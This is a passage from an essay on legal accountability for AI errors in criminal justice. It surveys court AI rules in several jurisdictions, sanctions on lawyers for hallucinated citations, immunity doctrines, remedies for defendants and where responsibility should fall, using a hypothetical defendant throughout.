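Virginia's rule is one of the weakest. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires "the involvement of a human decision-maker" in decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing, parole and similar matters. A judge who glanced at Dolan's risk score and copied the recommendation would probably comply. The statute also does not list arrests, so it would not affect the detective's decision to act on the face match. Dolan could raise "any challenge or objection permitted by law", as he could without the statute.

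The bill was stricter when it left Virginia's House of Delegates. According to VPAP (2025), a website that tracks the state's politics, that version provided that an AI recommendation "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision. The final text dropped the phrase, but this may not matter much because a judge can nearly always name a second reason. In Dolan's case, the judge could cite the old conviction, even though the risk score already counts it.

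The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy under which staff must "take reasonable steps to verify" the accuracy of what it produces. The policy must also cover judges, but only for work outside their role of deciding cases. When they are deciding cases, a separate standard says they "should" take those steps. A California judge therefore has a firmer duty to check an AI-drafted newsletter than an AI-drafted sentencing order. Checking whether a case exists does not threaten judges' independence, which the council may have wanted to protect. Neither provision covers risk scores or face matches, because both deal only with AI that generates new content.

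The EU's AI Act demands more. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. The high-risk list includes many police tools, and programs that help judges research or apply the law. If a remote face-recognition system identifies a suspect, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police.

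None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, an EU directive from 2016 restricts police decisions based solely on automated processing, unless national law authorises them and provides safeguards.

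The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would forbid judges to reach any outcome through an algorithm "alone". Officials who supervise a system could "accept, modify, or reject" its output. They would have to verify an output before using it, but the responsible officer could skip this step by recording reasons in writing, which is a large loophole. The draft would also ban risk scores without exception, and no authority could relax that ban. Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, still described the regulations as a draft in late November.

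An April 2026 policy of the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, bans AI from decisions and the preparation of judgments but allows it for research and translation, according to Prasad (2026) in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. Scroll.in's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* adds that the ban covers bail and sentencing, and that court officials and staff who break it may face disciplinary proceedings.

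China's Supreme People's Court took the position in 2022 that AI may not decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Under that position, AI results are for reference only, and the judge bears the responsibility.

| What the person must do | Where the rule applies | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in the decision | Virginia | A program sets bail and no official is involved |
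| Have a reason besides the output | India (draft), China | A judge gives the AI's answer as the only reason |
| Check the output for mistakes | California, for court staff | A clerk publishes an AI summary without checking it |
| Understand the system and be able to overrule it | EU, from December 2027 | A court gives nobody training in the tool |
| Decide without it | Gujarat; India (draft), for risk scores | A judge consults a risk score before setting bail |

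The stricter rules do not always protect defendants better. An Indian judge without a risk score still has to predict whether the accused will come to court, and the American bail research suggests that most judges do this less accurately than a well-tested algorithm. The EU's approach could do more good than a ban, but only if courts pay for the training and give reviewers enough time.

### Shenzhen's 600,000 cases

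China's rule matters most in Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people, where judges use a language model on a scale no American court has approached. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), says the model has been used in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024. It was first used for civil and commercial disputes and is now used in criminal cases too. The Supreme People's Court has added it to a national platform, and 23 courts are testing it before a general release.

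Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed about twenty of the judges and developers. In the routine he describes, the judge reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts the reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Deciding first should make it harder for the model to sway the judge. But the system can also summarise the file, identify the disputed issues and suggest questions for the hearing, all of which may happen before the judge decides. If a summary of Dolan's file left out his delivery job, the judge's provisional decision could rest on the model's mistake even though the model never suggested a verdict.

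Liu is more worried about the drafting. A model that always supplies well-organised arguments for the judge's first view may reinforce a mistake or a prejudice, which he calls an "echo of bias". He admits that there is not yet enough evidence for this, but it is plausible. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they changed their minds when they could not justify the result. With a model that can justify either result, they would lose that warning.

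Chinese judges are responsible for life for the quality of their decisions, which ought to make them read the drafts carefully. Outsiders have trouble checking whether it does. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, and the figure had recovered to just 11 million by 2025. Liu wants courts to publish every judgment, which would at least let researchers compare the reasons in cases decided with and without the model.

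### The lawyer who signs

In the United States, the clearest duties fall on lawyers. In July 2026 a California appeal court fined Eureka lawyer Carlton Floyd $1,500 for a brief with fabricated quotations. The court held that lawyers have a "nondelegable duty" to verify their authorities personally, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026). Dolan's lawyer may have a model or a paralegal find cases, but she is still responsible if the cases are false.

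A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for AI errors in it, even if another lawyer wrote it. In *Quinteros*, a civil case described in CCTLA's *Litigator Fall 2026* (2026), a trial lawyers' magazine, an outside contract lawyer had written the brief, but the appeal court upheld the penalty against the lawyers who filed it. The firm and three of its lawyers had to pay, and California's highest court declined to hear their appeal, according to California Courts' *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

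Judges do not have to prove that anyone used AI before sanctioning a lawyer for false citations. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes a court that fined a lawyer $7,500 on the principle that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief". This approach is sensible because a false citation does the same damage whoever invented it, and because the court avoids a long inquiry into how the brief was written.

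Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing now represents by signing that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Florida's judges will have to decide whether "accurately cited" also means that a case supports the point it is cited for. If it doesn't, the rule does not cover the misattributed citations that were most of the problem in Hannah Payne's case.

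The California Legislature has gone further with *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Dolan's lawyer would surely break this rule if she filed a model's motion unread, but not if she checked and rewrote it. It is less clear whether she would break it if she checked every citation but let the model choose the argument. *SB 574 Advances* (2026), by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes a late change to the bill's citation rule. The draft had required "the" lawyer responsible for a filing to read every citation, and the amended text requires only that "an" attorney responsible for it do so. A team can therefore share the reading, provided that somebody on it reads each case. The citation rule may have limited effect in criminal courts, since the statute's title describes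 it as relating to civil proceedings.

Most states follow the American Bar Association's model rules, which require the managers of a law office to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers behave ethically. A supervisor is personally responsible for a lawyer's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's order is still responsible for his own misconduct, unless the ethical question was debatable and the supervisor's answer was reasonable. These rules apply to prosecutors' offices as well as private firms.

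These duties also apply to public defenders. In 2006 the association's ethics committee advised that defenders with too many clients must refuse new ones, and that their supervisors must help to reduce the load. Few offices do this. A head of office who gives Dolan's lawyer a hundred cases and an AI subscription makes unchecked citations likely, but a court that finds one will probably fine only the lawyer.

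Myron Moskovitz, who runs an appellate law practice, thinks the fines are too small, and warned in *Bad AI citations* (Moskovitz, 2026) that the punishments might not stop fake law from becoming normal. Some invented figures illustrate the problem. If checking a motion takes three hours and a lawyer values her time at $100 an hour, she saves $300 by skipping the check. If courts catch and fine one unchecked motion in 50, a $1,500 fine costs her an average of $30 per motion. The fine would have to exceed $15,000 to deter her by itself. Published opinions and reports to the state bar probably deter lawyers more, because they damage a lawyer's reputation, which is worth more than $1,500.

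### What prosecutors must disclose, and why nobody can sue them

Dolan's prosecutor has the same duty to check her citations, and she must also disclose evidence that helps him. The US Supreme Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that prosecutors must find out about favourable evidence known to the police. She is therefore responsible for disclosing the other nineteen candidates on the face-recognition list, even if the detective never mentioned them. It is less clear whether she must find out what the software company knows. If its engineers have a list of faults that they never sent to the police, a court may decide that the engineers were not working for the prosecution and that she had no duty to find out about the list.

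The duty is also weaker once a record is gone. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defence does not violate the Constitution unless the police acted in bad faith. A program that automatically deletes old candidate lists could destroy Dolan's best evidence without anyone acting in bad faith. Legislatures can solve this by requiring police to keep the records, as California now does for AI-drafted police reports.

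If the prosecutor breaks these duties, Dolan almost certainly cannot sue her. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity from civil claims over bringing charges and presenting the state's case. The immunity protects even a prosecutor who knowingly uses false testimony, so it would surely protect one who carelessly files a false citation. The Court feared that the risk of having to pay damages would otherwise influence prosecutors' decisions.

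The immunity depends on what the prosecutor was doing, though. Prosecutors who act as investigators, or who swear to the facts in a warrant application, have only the weaker protection that police officers have. A prosecutor who ran the face search herself would be easier to sue than one who relied on the detective's search. This gives prosecutors a reason to avoid the software, even though a careful prosecutor ought to learn how it works.

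Suing the office is difficult too. John Thompson spent 18 years in a Louisiana prison, 14 of them on death row, after prosecutors hid a blood test. A jury awarded him $14 million. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) the Supreme Court overturned the award because one such failure did not prove that the office had been deliberately indifferent to training its lawyers. A plaintiff usually has to show a pattern of similar violations, and few defendants can find out what happened in other people's cases.

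The remaining option is discipline. Georgia's highest court suspended the prosecutor in Payne's case from appearing before it. The Nevada County inquiry shows that the question of discipline can stay open for a long time when prosecutors deny the problem.

### Judges

The usual remedy for a judge's mistake is an appeal, because judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without a hearing and without telling the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue him. The same immunity would probably protect a judge who signed an AI-drafted order without reading it.

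Judicial conduct bodies can punish judges, but they generally do not consider complaints that a ruling was wrong, because otherwise every losing party could use them as a second appeal. A complaint about AI should therefore concern the judge's method, not the result. Misreading a precedent is an ordinary legal error, whereas signing an order without checking that its precedents exist looks more like neglect of duty. In Payne's case, Land left open the possibility of further action by the state bar and by Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates judges.

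Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes a similar case in India, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had made up. Under the draft Indian regulations, accountability would rest "exclusively" on the officer who made the decision, and neither a hallucination nor the opacity of the system would count as a defence.

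### Police and the companies that sell to them

A federal civil-rights statute lets people sue police officers who violate their constitutional rights. But officers have qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier court decisions had clearly established that what they did was unlawful. This protection is stronger when police use new technology, because few earlier decisions deal with it. The November 2026 ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer* may help other people arrested because of a face match, but a single trial judge's decision usually does not establish the law for other courts.

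An officer who obtains a warrant can still be sued. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed claims against officers who ask for a warrant that no reasonably competent officer would have thought justified. An officer can also be liable for deliberately or recklessly leaving out facts that would have changed the judge's mind. If Dolan's detective told the judge about the match but left out that Dolan had ranked eighth in a second search, Dolan would have part of the basis for a claim.

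Cities do not have qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policies, customs or training caused the violation. In 2024, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 because officers had arrested him in front of his family over a false face recognition match. As part of the settlement, the city also limited when police can make arrests after face searches.

The vendor faces less legal risk, because it has a contract with the police and none with Dolan, and its terms will often describe every match as a lead that officers must confirm. Product-liability law can help people who never signed a contract, but American courts have hesitated to apply it to this kind of software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the PSA bail tool after a man released by a New Jersey court was accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court held that the PSA was not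 a "product" under the state's law, because it offered information and guidance and because the foundation did not distribute it commercially. A company that charges police for face-recognition software could not use the second argument.

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product-liability directive that expressly includes software. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Four months in jail does not fit any of these categories, unless it also caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Dolan would therefore probably still need a claim under national law.

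Contracts could fill part of the gap. India's draft would require every vendor agreement to divide liability for harm to litigants, give court officials a right to inspect the system, and protect the court from the cost of defects. The last clause shifts that cost to the vendor but does not give an injured defendant a claim of his own. An American police department could ask for terms that help defendants more directly, such as prompt notice of faults, permanent storage of search results and access for defence experts. A large department has the bargaining power to get these terms before it signs, which a defendant who asks later mostly lacks.

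### Repairing the harm to the defendant

A court that punishes whoever was at fault for an AI error can also help the defendant, who gains nothing from the punishment alone. The California Court of Appeal did both in *People v. Alvarez* (2025). LeRoy George Siddell, a defence lawyer, had opposed a motion to dismiss his client's appeal with a filing that cited a nonexistent case and misused two real ones. He had taken courses on AI and knew that it could invent cases, but he felt rushed and did not check. The court fined him $1,500 and notified the state bar. It also arranged a new lawyer for the client and restarted the written arguments.

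Alvarez did not have to prove that the false citations had hurt his chances, because the court caught the problem while his appeal was still open. If the problem had been discovered after he lost, he would probably have had to claim that his lawyer was ineffective and meet the demanding *Strickland* test. Such a mistake is far easier to repair early, which is a good reason for courts to check citations when lawyers file them.

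A new ruling, like the one that Georgia's highest court ordered for Payne, is the natural remedy when the mistake is in a judge's order, but it is not automatic. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a 2026 family case in California, one side's lawyer drafted an order with fake citations and the trial judge signed it. That side then lost and appealed. According to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, the appeal court refused to consider the fake citations because the lawyer had not raised the problem in time and had submitted the draft himself. The client therefore suffered for his lawyer's failure to check. A criminal defendant in that position could at least argue that his lawyer had been ineffective, which people in family courts usually can't do.

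If Dolan's arrest was unlawful, he might also be able to exclude the cheek swab that police took afterwards to compare with the crowbar. But judges do not exclude evidence for every police mistake. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. They found drugs and a gun, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use both because the error was isolated carelessness, not reckless or systematic. Police who act on one false match will make the same argument, though a force with a history of false matches would find it harder to call the next one isolated. Even if a judge excluded the first swab, officers could take another if they had enough independent evidence to get a warrant.

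Dismissal is rarer still. An unlawful arrest does not prevent a prosecution, and US courts generally fit the remedy to the harm. If a judge can restore a fair trial by excluding a match or ordering disclosure, the judge will not dismiss the case. Dismissal is more likely if the remaining evidence is too weak to support the charge, as it was in Kenosha, or if prosecutors have made a fair trial impossible.

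People harmed by AI errors in criminal cases often receive no compensation. When a court fines a lawyer, the money goes to the court. Most states have statutes that compensate people for wrongful convictions, but these rarely cover someone who spent months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, as happened to most of the known victims of false face matches. In many states, a convicted person who wants damages from their own lawyer must first get the conviction overturned or prove their innocence. If legislatures want to repair the harm as well as punish it, a good first step would be to pay people for wrongful detention before trial, since this wouldn't require deciding whether the software, the officer or the judge was to blame.

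### When a mistake does not count

An appeal court can find that AI led to a mistake and still uphold the conviction if it considers the mistake harmless. The meaning of "harmless" depends on the type of mistake. The table shows roughly how a federal court would deal with several possible errors in a case like Dolan's. Most state courts use similar tests.

| The error | What the appeal court asks | Who must persuade it |
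|---|---|---|
| The judge admits the DNA result without enough proof that it is reliable | Did it substantially influence the verdict? | The prosecution must show that it did not |
| Dolan cannot question an analyst whom he had a right to confront | Is it clear beyond reasonable doubt that this made no difference? | The prosecution |
| The prosecution hides the other face-match candidates | Is there a reasonable probability of a different result? | Dolan |
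| His lawyer relies on a fabricated case | Is there a reasonable probability of a different result? | Dolan |
| Nobody objects to an error at the trial | Was it obvious, did it affect the outcome, and would ignoring it damage the courts' integrity? | Dolan |
| The court wrongly makes him stand trial without a lawyer | Nothing, because he gets a new trial automatically | Nobody |

The answers to these questions usually depend on the strength of the other evidence. If the jury saw a clear video of Dolan inside the pharmacy, almost any error about the DNA would be harmless. If the only other evidence was the night cleaner's identification, the same error could easily lead to a new trial. A court might also count the same evidence twice by calling a wrongly admitted face match harmless because of an identification that the match had led to.

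When a judge's order cites fabricated cases on a pure question of law, appeal judges can look up the real cases and uphold the order if its result was right. This is harder when the decision was at the trial judge's discretion, as with bail or the length of a sentence, because the defendant is entitled to that judge's own reasons, and nobody can know what they would have been without the fabricated cases.

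A judge might also let a model make the whole decision and sign whatever it wrote. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the wrong kind of judicial officer had supervised jury selection, and it refused to treat the error as harmless. It wrote that defendants have a basic right to have the critical stages of a trial "conducted by a person with jurisdiction to preside". A defendant could argue that a judge who merely signs a model's decision violates this right, and that he should get a new hearing even if the model was correct. This would turn the role claim into an enforceable right. However, he would struggle to prove that the judge merely signed, since judges' deliberations are normally secret and a signature doesn't show who made the decision.

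### Does the last person take the blame for everyone?

Most of these rules place responsibility on the person closest to the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control over it, and this protects the system and the people who built it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had reportedly been watching a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators also criticised its safety culture.

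India's draft regulations could create the same problem in courtrooms. Senior judges would approve each AI system, and courts would have to presume in favour of adopting AI. The vendor would have to compensate the court for defects, but the officer who used the output would be "exclusively" accountable for a bad decision. A junior judge with a heavy caseload could therefore be held accountable for relying on a system they did not choose, cannot inspect and may not have time to question.

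Supporters of undivided responsibility can fairly reply that if five people share the blame for an error, each may assume that somebody else is checking. That may have happened in Payne's case, where nobody caught the false citations before the order went out. A person who knows that she alone will answer for a brief has a strong reason to read it. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the court only has to look at the signature.

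This argument is convincing when the person can find the mistake with reasonable effort. Dolan's lawyer can read six cases in three hours, so she should answer fully for them, as the California courts have held. The argument is much weaker for the face match. However careful the detective was, she could not see why the program preferred Dolan's photograph, and the threat of punishment would not change that. It is fair to hold her responsible for what she was able to do, such as checking where Dolan's phone was or telling the judge about the other candidates. Whoever chose the program, set its threshold and decided against testing it on poor video should answer for the rest.

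Too much personal responsibility can make review worse. A judge who expects blame for every bad release may find it safest to follow the official tool, as Albright's findings from Kentucky suggest. Heavy penalties may also lead people to hide their use of AI, or to delay reporting a mistake that would have been harmless if corrected quickly.

Two people can each be fully responsible for the same error if each could have prevented it. In *Quinteros* the court penalised the firm as well as three of its lawyers, and in Payne's case the court admonished the prosecutor's office without excusing the prosecutor. A legislature could apply this principle to AI tools by making the agency that buys a tool responsible for its testing, its settings and the time allowed for review, while the official who uses it remains responsible for her own decision. If a court buys software on the promise that a judge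 can review each draft in five minutes, it should have to record that promise, so that a defendant whose case needed an hour could show who had decided that five minutes was enough.
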